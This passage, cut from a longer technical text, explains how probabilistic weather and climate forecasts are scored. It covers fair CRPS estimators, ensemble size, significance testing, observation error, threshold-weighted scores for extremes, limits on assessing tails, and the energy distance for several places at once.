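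Which of these to use depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Ensemble forecasts*, in the documentation of the software package scoringrules, argues that decision-makers have only the ensemble members, not the unknown distribution behind them, so the package uses the ordinary CRPS by default. This argument is sound for operational forecasts with a fixed ensemble size, but much weaker for comparisons of climate models, where the number of runs mostly reflects an institute's computing budget.

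Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, make the same distinction and prove that four estimators in the literature reduce to two, the ordinary one and the fair one. For a Canadian ensemble of 21 members forecasting wind speed at one point in France 42 hours ahead, the average score for 2011 was about 0.75 metres per second with the ordinary estimator and 0.70 with the fair one. The fair average barely changed as they varied the number of members from two to 21. They nevertheless write that the fair estimator is unbiased only above about 20 members, which contradicts Ferro's proof. It is noisy with few members but unbiased from two upwards.

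The fair estimator is correct only when ensemble members behave like random draws. Some statistical methods instead produce evenly spaced quantiles, for which Zamo and Naveau find that the fair estimator is too low and the ordinary one very accurate. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 200-member ensemble with a ten-member benchmark. Because the 200 members are not interchangeable, it reduces them to ten quantiles instead of using the fair CRPS. The comparison is still not quite equal, because ten well-placed quantiles have almost no sampling penalty, whereas ten random members of a perfect ensemble score 10% too high. *GenCast* keeps the ordinary estimator for a related reason. Its members start from a limited set of initial states, which have to be reused to make more members.

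Scoring a single member can favor the wrong forecast. If the chance of rain is ¼, a one-member forecast that is always "dry" has an expected Brier score of ¼, while one that is "rain" a quarter of the time, as it should be, gets a worse score of ⅜. Ferro proves that with one member the only fair scores are useless ones that rate every reasonable distribution equally. Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, use the fair CRPS for ensembles of different sizes but drop the spread term for a single run, which leaves the absolute error. One run of a perfect model then has an expected score twice that of its ensemble. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, a protocol for testing climate models against the record since 2015, treat the fair CRPS of one run as undefined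 and ask for at least three runs, ideally ten.

### The trouble with two members

If an ensemble has two members, 0 and 40°C, and the observation is 20°C, the average absolute error is 20°C and half the gap between the members is also 20°C. The fair CRPS is the difference between these two quantities, so it is zero, a perfect score. The table shows other pairs for the same observation and a third score that Lang and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts devised to address this problem.

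| Members (°C) | Ordinary CRPS | Fair CRPS | Almost fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 and 21 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0 and 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 21 and 40 | 5.75 | 1 | 1.24 |

A two-member ensemble has a fair CRPS of zero whenever the observation lies between its members. If both members are on the same side of the observation, the score is the error of the nearer one, however far away the other is. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning ocean model, derives both results.

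The fair CRPS of a two-member ensemble is correct on average. Suppose the observation is 20°C and the members are drawn independently from a distribution with half its probability at 0°C and half at 40°C. Half the time both members have the same value and the score is 20°C. Otherwise they fall on opposite sides of the observation and the score is 0°C. The average is 10°C, which is exactly the CRPS of the distribution. The score can still cause problems in training, which adjusts a model according to how the score changes when each member moves. The score does not change while the members stay on opposite sides of the observation, so a forecast with errors of 20°C in both directions leads to no correction.

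Larger ensembles have a milder version of this. If every member but one equals the observation, the remaining member can take any value without affecting the fair CRPS. Ferro shows that a fair score for yes-or-no events must have this property, because otherwise a forecaster who thinks an event unlikely would expect a better score from issuing an ensemble in which it never happens.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, were concerned that the low numerical precision common in machine learning makes such cases more likely. Their almost fair CRPS is a weighted average:

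α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS

One version of the forecasting system was trained with four members and another with two, both with α = 0.95, the value in the table. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) uses the same score and α. The small ordinary CRPS part of the score pulls the members 0 and 40 towards 20, but adds a small bias. With two members the bias is 1/40 of E|X − X′|/2, the same as for the ordinary CRPS with 40 members. For normal data, the best-scoring standard deviation is then about 5% too small.

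Training also creates a subtler problem when the members can influence one another. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) studies programs that correct a finished ensemble using all its members together. In a simplified case, the program can only rescale each member's deviation from the ensemble mean, and the right factor is 1 if the original ensemble is already reliable. When the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather have equal variances, however, Roberts's formula for the factor that minimizes the fair CRPS gives 1.23 for ten members and 2.37 for three. The rescaled members all contain the same ensemble mean, so they are no longer independent draws, and excess spread improves the fair CRPS while making the forecast worse. Roberts avoids the problem with a network that corrects each member separately, using other dates in the same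 forecast instead of other members.

### How far to trust a ranking

The unbiased estimate of the distance is still noisy. With independent normal data, its standard deviation for a perfect model is about 0.45σ × (1/M + 1/K). For thirty simulated and thirty observed maxima this is 0.03σ, about the true distance of a model whose mean is off by a third of a standard deviation. A single record of that length is not enough to reliably distinguish such a model from a perfect one.

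Hot days tend to follow hot days, so a month of daily data contains less information than the same number of independent days. Suppose the correlation between the maximum temperatures of two days k days apart is 0.7ᵏ. For normal data, the 31 days of July then contribute as much noise to the Cramér distance as nine independent days would. The fair estimator treats all 31 days as independent, so it removes less than a third of the bias. An evaluator can fix the problem by averaging the gaps |xᵢ − xⱼ| and |yᵢ − yⱼ| only over pairs of days from different years, which are close to independent.

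Neighbouring grid cells have similar weather on most days, so averaging over 154 European cells reduces the noise far less than averaging over 154 unrelated places. Persistence in the observations is the same for every model and does not bias a ranking, as the proof of k-propriety showed. If the evaluator uses the ordinary distance, however, persistence in a simulation does bias the ranking, because a model whose weather changes too slowly has a higher floor.

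A block bootstrap estimates sampling noise without a formula for the dependence between days. The evaluator draws blocks of consecutive days, or whole years, at random with replacement until the new record is as long as the original. This is repeated a thousand times, and the difference between two models is recalculated each time. The spread of these differences shows how much the result depends on which years happened to occur. Days within a block keep their order, so the new records have nearly the same persistence as the real one. The blocks have to be longer than a typical warm spell, but the longer they are, the fewer there are to choose from.

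Bootstrapped distances for a single model are too high on average, because each resampled record is itself a finite sample and the bias formula applies a second time. The difference between two models' distances is safer to bootstrap, provided both models have the same number of values and are compared with the same resampled observations.

Watson-Parris and colleagues resample years, ensemble members and observational data sets, and treat models as tied if their scores differ by less than the resulting intervals. For maps, they resample spatial blocks. They leave quantities such as the global warming trend out of the ranking because the record contains only one value of each, and a better model will sometimes score worse by chance.

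A permutation test checks whether a simulation differs detectably from the observations. If both come from the same distribution, the labels "simulated" and "observed" are arbitrary. The evaluator shuffles the labels many times, recalculates the distance each time and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original distance. Shuffling whole years or whole maps preserves the dependence within them. French, Kokoszka and McGinnis (2024), in *Spatiotemporal functional permutation tests*, apply the idea to fifteen regional simulations of North American temperature and the ERA5 reanalysis for 1950–2004.

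A small number of possible shuffles can severely limit the test. If the evaluator exchanges whole 55-year histories, one reanalysis and fifteen simulations allow only sixteen choices of which history to call observed. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/16, or 0.0625, so the test can never reject at the usual 5% level. Exchanging the histories separately within each year would give many more arrangements but requires the years to be independent. French and colleagues compare a standard and a stratified procedure and find that the stratified one detects differences far better but needs slightly stronger assumptions.

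A test result is also a poor basis for ranking. Every model has some error, so a test will reject all of them if the record is long enough and may reject none if it is short. Too much spread can also make a model more likely to pass, which is one reason Watson-Parris and colleagues keep their consistency test out of the scores.

Forecasts for a series of dates are usually compared with the test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It takes the difference between two forecasters' scores on each date, averages the differences and divides by the standard error of that average, allowing for correlation between dates. Suppose one forecaster's CRPS is lower by 0.04°C on average over 365 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.3°C. If the days were independent, the ratio would be 2.5, above the usual significance threshold of about 2. If the correlation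 is 0.5 between successive days and halves with each further day, the standard error is √3 times larger and the ratio is only 1.5.

The test can also compare two free-running simulations, since the difference between their mean CRPS values equals the difference between their Cramér distances. It then accounts for chance variation in the observed years but not in the simulated ones. Any test applied cell by cell produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about eight of 154 cells would show a difference between two equally good models. French and colleagues avoid this by testing one statistic for the whole region, but that statistic cannot show where a model fails.

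### Errors in the observations

Suppose true daily maxima have a standard deviation of 4°C and measurement errors add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1°C. The recorded maxima have a standard deviation of 4.12°C. The Cramér distance between the true and recorded distributions is 0.0005°C, so random errors of this size hardly affect the evaluation of a free-running simulation. A systematic error of 0.5°C produces a distance of 0.018°C, over thirty times as much.

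Observation error matters more for forecasts of specific dates, because the forecast for tomorrow may have a spread of only 1°C. With an observation error of the same size, the forecast with the best expected CRPS has a standard deviation of 1.41°C, which is right for the thermometer reading but too wide for the actual temperature. Ferro made this point in general in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (2017). When observations contain errors, proper scores reward good forecasts of the observations instead of the truth, and a change in instrument quality can look like a change in forecast quality.

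Ferro's remedy is to correct the score so that its average, over the possible errors, equals the score against the truth. For a yes-or-no event that the record gets wrong with probability r in either direction, the corrected score is

[(1 − r) s(p, y) − r s(p, 1 − y)] / (1 − 2r)

where p is the forecast probability, y is the recorded outcome (1 or 0) and s is the ordinary score. Take a forecast of 0.9 and a record that is wrong 10% of the time. The corrected Brier score is −0.09 if the record shows the event and 0.91 if it does not. When the event really happens, the average is 0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.01, exactly the Brier score against the truth. As with the fair estimators, single values can be negative because the average has to come out right. For temperatures and other numerical variables, Ferro proposed corrected forms of the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only means and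 variances. The correction is only as good as the evaluator's knowledge of the error rate.

In *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2021), Julie Bessac and Philippe Naveau average the score over the possible true values, given the recorded one. In a climate with a mean of 28°C and a standard deviation of 4°C, if the recorded value is 35°C and the error has a standard deviation of 1°C, the expected true value is about 34.6°C. This is because days slightly cooler than 35°C are more common than days slightly hotter, so more of them are recorded as 35°C by mistake. If the assumed climate and error are right, the average score over many dates matches the average score against the truth, because the possible true values have the same distribution as the real ones.

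Watson-Parris and colleagues use several data sets for the same quantity, such as three for global temperature. They average the fair CRPS over random draws from these data sets and their stated errors, using the same draws for every model. This keeps the quirks of any one data set from determining the ranking. The score still rewards excess spread, because every draw contains an error.

The distance between two reanalyses can also serve as a benchmark, as it did for Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, since a model can't be faulted for being as far from either reanalysis as they are from each other. This benchmark is stricter than it looks because the two reanalyses share the same weather. Chance differences in which years were hot largely cancel between them, whereas a free-running model has hot years of its own. Suppose the two reanalyses differ by a shift of 0.2σ, which gives a distance of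 0.011σ. A flawless model with thirty simulated maxima has an average distance of 0.038σ from either, and would usually seem to fail. Using the fair estimator for the model and the ordinary distance for the pair of reanalyses corrects this. The fair correction is unsuitable for the pair because it assumes independent samples and would make the distance between them negative.

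## Extremes and weighted versions

Fair estimators correct the Cramér distance for sample size, but the corrected distance still weights every millimetre of rain and every degree of temperature equally. Extremes have small probabilities, and because the distance squares errors in probability, small errors add almost nothing to it.

### How little the tail contributes

Suppose that the true chance of a day's rainfall exceeding each level between 100 and 150 mm is 0.010, and that a simulation gives 0.005. The simulation has half as many such days as it should, a serious fault for anyone designing a drain. Its contribution to the Cramér distance is

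0.005² × 50 mm = 0.00125 mm

Now suppose the same simulation has an error of 0.05 in the probability over a stretch of 10 mm near the median. That contributes

0.05² × 10 mm = 0.025 mm

which is twenty times as much, although few users would notice the error. Even a simulation with no days above 100 mm at all would add only 0.005 mm in the tail. Squaring is largely responsible. In the area between the CDFs, which does not square the gap, the error near the median counts only twice as much as the halved tail.

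The CRPS also responds weakly to the tails. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, split the mean CRPS of rainfall forecasts into contributions from each threshold and found that light and moderate amounts dominated it. Virdee and colleagues found a similarly weak response to the tails in CMIP6 temperatures.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the cases in which an extreme occurred fails as a way to focus on extremes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show why with a simple experiment in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. The outcome has a standard normal distribution, and a third of its variance is predictable. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and issues the correct distribution each time. A second forecaster always issues the long-term distribution. The third, whom they call the extremist, adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

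| Forecaster | Mean CRPS, all cases | Mean CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-term distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. This happens because extreme outcomes are partly due to chance. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06, but only a third of the variance was predictable, so the perfect forecasts made before them average a third as much, 0.69. On these outcomes, the perfect forecasts are 1.37 too low on average, while the extremist's are 1.13 too high. Lerch and colleagues conclude that under this kind of evaluation "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". When outcomes are highly predictable, the perfect forecaster scores best on the extreme cases too.

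The same selection happens informally. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how organisations tend to examine forecasts only after something has gone wrong. A forecaster can then exaggerate the risk without penalty, because nobody checks the forecasts when no disaster occurs.

Scoring only the extreme cases is equivalent, for ranking purposes, to multiplying each score by a weight that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for others. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that any such weight makes a proper score improper unless it is constant. Let S(F, y) be a proper score, w(y) the weight and g the true density. The expected weighted score is

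∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy

The product w(y)g(y), divided by its integral, is the density of a distribution G_w. The expected weighted score is then a constant times s(F, G_w), the expected score of F if G_w were the truth. Because S is proper, the best forecast is G_w, not G.

In the invented July, the shares of days in four five-degree bins from 20°C upwards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If an evaluator counts each day above 35°C ten times, the weighted shares become 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, which total 1.9. The forecast with the best expected score therefore gives very hot days a probability of 1.0/1.9, or 53%, although the true probability is 10%. For a free-running simulation, weighting the observed days this way has the same effect as entering each very hot day in the record ten times.

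In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model to produce radar maps of rain over Germany, up to 30 minutes ahead, from satellite images. They tested it on two sets of 122,644 cases from 2020, one sampled at random and the other over-representing rainy scenes, as is common in this field. The model forecast at least light rain 1.54 times as often as it occurred in the random sample, but only 0.69 times as often in the rain-rich set. A developer using the rain-rich set would therefore have made the model forecast more rain when it already forecast too much.

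### A weight inside the integral

The remedy is to weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

and the weighted Cramér distance, which Thorarinsdottir and colleagues define in their paper on climate models, is

∫ w(x) (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The weight w(x) may be any non-negative function that does not depend on the observations. Multiplying the squared gap at a threshold by a fixed number does not change which F(x) minimizes its average, so the weighted score is still proper. The relation between the unweighted CRPS and the Cramér distance also holds with w(x) inside every integral. The mean threshold-weighted CRPS over a record is therefore the weighted Cramér distance plus ∫ w G(1 − G) dx, which is the same for every simulation.

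In the rainfall example, a weight of 1 above 100 mm and 0 below removes the error near the median and leaves the 0.00125 mm from the tail. In the experiment with the extremist, a weight of 1 above 1.64 gives the perfect forecaster a score of 0.018, the long-term distribution 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, again the worst.

If the weight is 1 from a threshold t upwards and 0 below it, the weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS calculated after every forecast value below t is replaced by t, and the observation too if it is below t. Both new CDFs are 0 below t, so they do not differ there. From t upwards, neither CDF changes, because the share of values at or below any x of at least t stays the same. Likewise, the weighted Cramér distance between two samples is the ordinary Cramér distance after the same replacement in both.

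With a threshold of 34°C, the five-member forecast of 30, 32, 33, 34 and 36°C becomes 34, 34, 34, 34 and 36. If the day reached 35°C, the members' average distance from the observation is 1.0°C and half the average gap between two members is 0.32°C, so the score is 0.68°C. This is the part of the original CRPS of 1.28°C that came from above 34°C. If the day had reached only 29°C, the observation would also become 34, and the score would be 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08°C. This score penalizes the false alarm of putting a fifth of the probability above 34°C on a day that stayed below it. The penalty disappears when an evaluator scores only extreme cases.

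For simulations of the invented July, a threshold of 30°C gives the following distances.

| Simulation | Cramér distance (°C) | Part above 30°C (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 28°C every day | 1.00 | 0.19 |

Simulation A has the right three days above 30°C, so its weighted distance is zero. B and the constant simulation have the same weighted distance, because neither has any day above 30°C and the weight is zero at or below that temperature. A weight that is zero anywhere makes the score proper but not strictly proper, so an evaluator also needs the unweighted distance.

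In 2017, Hajo Holzmann and Bernhard Klar proposed another score that does weight the outcomes. It first replaces the forecast with its conditional distribution, given that the threshold has been exceeded, which makes the score proper. However, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance of passing 35°C and one who gives 50% get the same score if they agree on how hot such days would be. An ensemble with no member above the threshold has no conditional distribution to score. In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022), Allen, Bhend and colleagues compare several such scores and recommend the threshold-weighted CRPS, or a closely related score that is identical to it for a single threshold.

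### Choosing the weight

The natural weight reflects how much errors at each threshold harm the people who use the simulation. When this is unknown, *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), the guide to a software package, suggests taking the threshold from a weather service's warning levels. The weight can also rise smoothly around the threshold, for example as a normal CDF. A normal CDF is positive everywhere, so the score stays strictly proper, and small changes in the threshold affect the score less.

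A fixed threshold such as 35°C can be routine in one cell and unheard of in another, so researchers often use quantiles instead. *New approach for stochastic downscaling and bias correction of daily mean temperatures* (2019) uses the plain Cramér distance and three weighted versions to compare distributions. The weighted versions are for the top 5%, the middle 10% and the bottom 5% of each cell's observed temperatures.

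Setting the weight's threshold at a quantile of the record under test is slightly risky, because the weight then depends on the outcomes. With only one observation, for example, the 95% quantile is the observation itself. The weighted distance then counts only the simulated probability above that value, so any simulation that is cold enough gets a perfect score of zero. With thousands of days the quantile hardly changes and the effect should be small, but taking the quantile from an earlier period easily avoids it.

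Choosing the weight after seeing the results does more harm. In the decision example, simulation D had a Cramér distance of 0.026°C and C had 0.160°C. If an evaluator counts only thresholds above 34°C, C has a distance of zero and D has 0.013°C. Someone who prefers C can report that result and call it a test of extremes. Both weights are legitimate when fixed in advance, but propriety gives no guarantee when the evaluator picks the best of several attempts. Significance tests also become misleading. If two models are equally good and an evaluator tries ten independent weights at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 40%. Overlapping thresholds reduce this chance but don't remove the problem. Evaluators can avoid it by publishing the weight beforehand or reporting results for a range of thresholds.

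### Evidence from heavy rain and broken records

Loveday and Hertneky used a weighted score to compare an AI model with a physical one on extreme rain. The AI model was GraphCast, run on a 0.25-degree grid and started from the US weather service's analyses. The physical model was the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), whose 3 km grid can represent individual storms. For 973 forecasts from January 2022 to August 2024, they compared six-hour rainfall totals, up to 48 hours ahead, with gauges at US weather stations. The weight was 1 above each station's 99th percentile, which they took from a reanalysis for 1990–2020.

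HRRR and GraphCast each give a single value per cell, so Loveday and Hertneky treated the cells around each station as an ensemble. They matched the areas by comparing 7 × 9 HRRR cells with one GraphCast cell, and 21 × 27 HRRR cells with 3 × 3 GraphCast cells.

| Comparison | Ordinary CRPS | Weighted above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One cell against one cell | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better throughout |
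| Equal areas | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short lead times |

With the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better in just one case, six hours ahead with the larger area.

GraphCast scored well on single cells partly because it forecast heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it. A model that puts a storm at the wrong station is penalized twice, while a model with no storm is penalized once. A simulation with a warm spell on the wrong dates is also penalized twice. Treating surrounding cells as an ensemble reduces this double penalty, and HRRR's weighted scores improved more than GraphCast's as the area covered by those cells grew.

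The matched areas also favour HRRR because Loveday and Hertneky used the ordinary estimator, which penalizes small ensembles, and compared a single GraphCast cell with 63 HRRR cells. They chose this estimator because they were scoring the set of cells as a finished forecast, and because neighbouring cells are too alike to count as 63 independent members. Despite this advantage, HRRR did not keep its lead on extremes beyond the first hours. The results describe these neighbourhood forecasts and may not carry over to other ways of using the models.

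Another way to compare single-valued forecasts fairly is to convert them statistically into distributions. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) did this for three AI models and the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using 702 forecast start times in 2020 on a global grid of 29,040 points. The conversion finds the distributions with the lowest CRPS among those where a higher forecast value never leads to a lower distribution. The ranking hardly changed across thresholds up to and including historical records, and the AI models GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings. Because the conversion uses the same observations as the scoring, these scores measure how much information a forecast contains, and a user who took the raw output at face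 value could do worse.

This matters for an earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that AI models underestimate record-breaking events, and that the underestimate grows with the margin by which an event exceeds the old record. They scored the cases in which records were broken. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern. In the experiment with the extremist, the perfect forecast falls short of an outcome y by two thirds of y on average, so the shortfall grows with the outcome.

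Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physical ensemble without discarding any cases. For each land cell and month, they took the record value from 1979–2021 and scored forecasts for 2022 with a weight of 1 beyond it. They then moved the threshold further out in steps scaled to how much that month's extreme varies from year to year. They used the fair estimator because the ensembles had between 32 and 64 members. The AI ensembles were better for heat and cold records at almost every lead time and distance beyond the record. Their advantage for heat grew with distance, partly because the physical ensemble forecast very large exceedances too often. For wind, the advantage shrank with distance and lead time.

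Some of the improvement came mainly from cases in which no record was broken, so a better tail score does not always mean better warning of record-breaking events. In a separate check on single-valued forecasts for 2020, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that switching reference data sets could reverse the ranking of models. This is an important caveat because AI models learn mostly from the ERA5 reanalysis, which evaluators then use as the truth.

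A weighted score also needs a representative set of cases. Metzl and colleagues varied a setting that makes their rain model follow the satellite images more strongly. As the setting rose from 1 to 4, the threshold-weighted CRPS worsened from 0.63 to 0.92 on the random sample but improved from 3.91 to 3.45 on the rain-rich set. They recovered the right answer from the rain-rich set by weighting each case by the inverse of its known chance of inclusion. This correction is impossible for hand-picked collections of notable storms, because the chance of inclusion is unknown.

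### Too few observations in the tail

Weighting emphasizes the tail but adds no data there. In the rainfall example, suppose an evaluator has 50 independent observations and counts only thresholds from 100 to 150 mm. The chance that none of the 50 exceeds 100 mm is 60%. If none does, the observed frequency is zero, which is closer to the wrong simulation's probability of 0.005 than to the true 0.010, so the wrong simulation wins. In the remaining cases it loses by enough that the truth wins on average, as propriety requires, but an evaluator has only one record.

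Lerch and colleagues found the same thing with samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, a test based on the weighted CRPS increasingly preferred a normal distribution, whose tail was too light, to a better forecast with a heavier tail. Once the threshold exceeds every observation, the forecast with the lightest tail always scores best. They also tested whether weighted scores are better than unweighted ones at detecting differences between forecasts in general, and found little benefit. Weighting is useful for focusing an evaluation on the outcomes that matter to the user, but it does not make the result more certain.

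### Tail behaviour that no score can separate

Statisticians often describe a tail by how quickly the probability of exceeding a level falls as the level rises indefinitely. This probability falls exponentially or faster for light tails and as a power of the level for heavy tails, where the tail index measures how slowly it falls. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably tell such tails apart. Other researchers had already shown this for the weighted CRPS.

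Let G be the truth and F a distribution with a heavier tail. Mix a small share λ of F into G to obtain F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G. However small λ is, F_λ has the heavy tail of F, because far enough out nearly all its probability comes from F. But for any proper score with finite expected values,

s(F_λ, G) − s(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (s(G, F) − s(F, F))

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero with λ. The proof uses only propriety. If F_λ were the truth, G could not score better than F_λ, and since G makes up nearly all of that truth, F_λ cannot score much worse than G when G is the truth. For the Cramér distance the result is immediate, since F_λ − G = λ(F − G) and the distance is λ² times that between F and G.

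For example, suppose the true distribution of daily rainfall on wet days is exponential with a mean of 10 mm, so the chance of exceeding x mm is e^(−x/10). Let F have the same mean but a heavy tail, with an exceedance chance of (1 + x/20)^(−3). If the mixture gives F a weight of λ = 0.01 and the true distribution the rest, its Cramér distance from the truth is only about 0.00001 mm. Yet the ratio of the mixture's exceedance chance to the true one grows without limit as x increases.

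| Level (mm) | True chance | Chance in the mixture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0069 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000091 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0.0000000021 | 0.0000075 | about 3,600 |

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result, and combining several scores does not avoid it. The paper proposes checking calibration in the tail directly instead of ranking forecasts by score for this purpose. The check is whether exceedances of increasingly high thresholds are as frequent and as large as the forecasts imply.

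One reply is that few users need the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb note that it is mostly used to estimate something else, such as a high quantile, and proper scores exist for quantiles. An engineer who designs for 100 mm can score the probability of exceeding 100 mm. The example also suggests that the difficulty comes partly from limited data. In 11,000 wet days, the true distribution would produce an average of 0.5 days above 100 mm and the mixture 1.0, and no method can reliably distinguish the two from one record.

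Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)-th largest and score these ratios instead of the raw values. For heavy-tailed data, the distribution of the ratios approaches a Pareto distribution that depends only on the tail index, so an ordinary proper score can compare the tail indices that different models imply. The (k+1)-th largest observation acts as a threshold that rises as the sample grows, which shrinks the share of bulk data in the comparison. A fixed threshold does not isolate the tail index in this way, because it always covers the same part of the distribution.

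In their simulations, the method could distinguish tail indices even with fairly small samples, and they applied it to motor insurance claims. The method does not yet solve the problem for weather. Its theory assumes independent observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, which may suit rainfall but rarely suits temperature, and the result depends on the choice of k. It also cannot separate two models with the same tail index, even if one gives twice the correct chance of 100 mm of rain.

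## Several places and variables at once

Threshold weighting, like every method described so far, applies to one variable at one place. But a river floods when heavy rain falls over most of its basin within a few days, and a power grid is under the most strain when a heatwave covers several cities at once. These events involve the way weather at different places varies together, which statisticians call dependence. A simulation can get the dependence wrong and still have the right distribution in every grid cell, in which case a Cramér distance computed cell by cell would be zero.

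### Two sites that always agree

Suppose each of two sites is either 1°C warmer or 1°C colder than average, with equal chance. In reality the two sites always agree, but in the simulation they are independent, so they disagree on half of all days.

| Quantity | Truth | Simulation | Cramér distance (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at either site | −1 or 1, equally likely | −1 or 1, equally likely | 0 |
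| Average of the two sites | −1 or 1, equally likely | −1 (25%), 0 (50%), 1 (25%) | 0.125 |
| Higher of the two | −1 or 1, equally likely | −1 (25%), 1 (75%) | 0.125 |
| Gap between the sites | always 0 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 0.5 |

For the average of the two sites, the CDFs differ by 0.25 between −1 and 1°C, so the Cramér distance is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. The distance at each separate site is zero, so the sum over sites is also zero, and it would be zero for a thousand such sites. Yet the simulation has both sites warm on a quarter of days instead of half, which would matter to anyone who supplies electricity to both.

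### The energy score and the energy distance

Gneiting and Raftery extended the CRPS to several values at once by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two points. If a forecast covers d places or variables, each ensemble member is a point in d dimensions, and so is the observation y. The energy score is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared components. With one variable, the length is the absolute value and the energy score is the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

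The corresponding distance between a simulation and a record is the energy distance, here in its squared form:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

For one variable, the energy distance is twice the Cramér distance. *Energy statistics* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) shows that it is zero only when the two joint distributions are the same, including the dependence among their components. It ranks simulations in the same order as their mean energy score over the record, just as the Cramér distance and the mean CRPS give the same ranking for one variable.

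In the example, the simulated points are the four corners of a square with sides of 2, and the true points are two opposite corners. The average distance between a simulated and a true point is 1.71. Two simulated points are also 1.71 apart on average, and two true points are 1.41 apart. The energy distance is twice the first average minus the other two, or 3.41 − 1.71 − 1.41 = 0.29, so it detects the error that comparing each site separately misses.

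### Why the axes should not matter

The Cramér distance could also be extended by comparing joint CDFs, which give the probability that the first value is at most x₁ and the second at most x₂. But the resulting distance would depend on the choice of axes.

Suppose a valley runs from south-west to north-east and the real wind always blows along it, in either direction with equal chance. In the simulation, the wind blows across the valley half the time. With axes pointing east and north, the real wind is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while the simulated wind is equally likely to be any of the four points (±1, ±1), as for the two sites. The squared difference between the joint CDFs, integrated over both thresholds, is 0.25.

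Another evaluator may prefer axes along and across the valley. The true wind then has no cross-valley component, while the simulated wind has one of −1.41 a quarter of the time. For any cross-valley threshold between −1.41 and 0, the joint CDFs differ by 0.25 however high the along-valley threshold goes, so the integral is infinite. Weighting the gaps by how often the true values occur, as the Cramér–von Mises criterion does, makes the result finite, but it still doubles from 0.031 to 0.063 when the axes are rotated. The energy distance is 0.29 with either set of axes, because rotating the axes does not change the distance between any two points.

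Székely and Rizzo also consider distances that square the gap between the Fourier transforms of two distributions and integrate it with a continuous, positive weight. They show that the energy distance is, up to a constant factor, the only one of these that is both unaffected by rotation and proportional to the scale of the data, so that it doubles when every value doubles.

### Variables in different units

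A straight-line distance adds the squares of its components, which makes no sense when one is in degrees and another in millimetres. If two days differ by 2°C and 10 mm of rain, the distance between them is 10.2 with rain in millimetres and 2.0 with rain in metres. The choice of unit therefore determines whether rain dominates the evaluation or barely affects it.

Evaluators scale the variables before computing the energy distance, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation. The function described in R Documentation's *Energy distance score* leaves the data unscaled by default but can standardize both samples using the first one. The observations should then be the first sample, because if the simulation supplies the standard deviation, each model is scored on its own scale, and too much variability in a model makes its errors look smaller. Eastward and northward wind need a common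 divisor, since separate ones would make the result depend on the choice of axes. Scaling also determines how much each variable counts. Dividing by the standard deviation treats a typical departure in rainfall as equal to a typical departure in temperature.

### Does the energy score detect wrong correlations?

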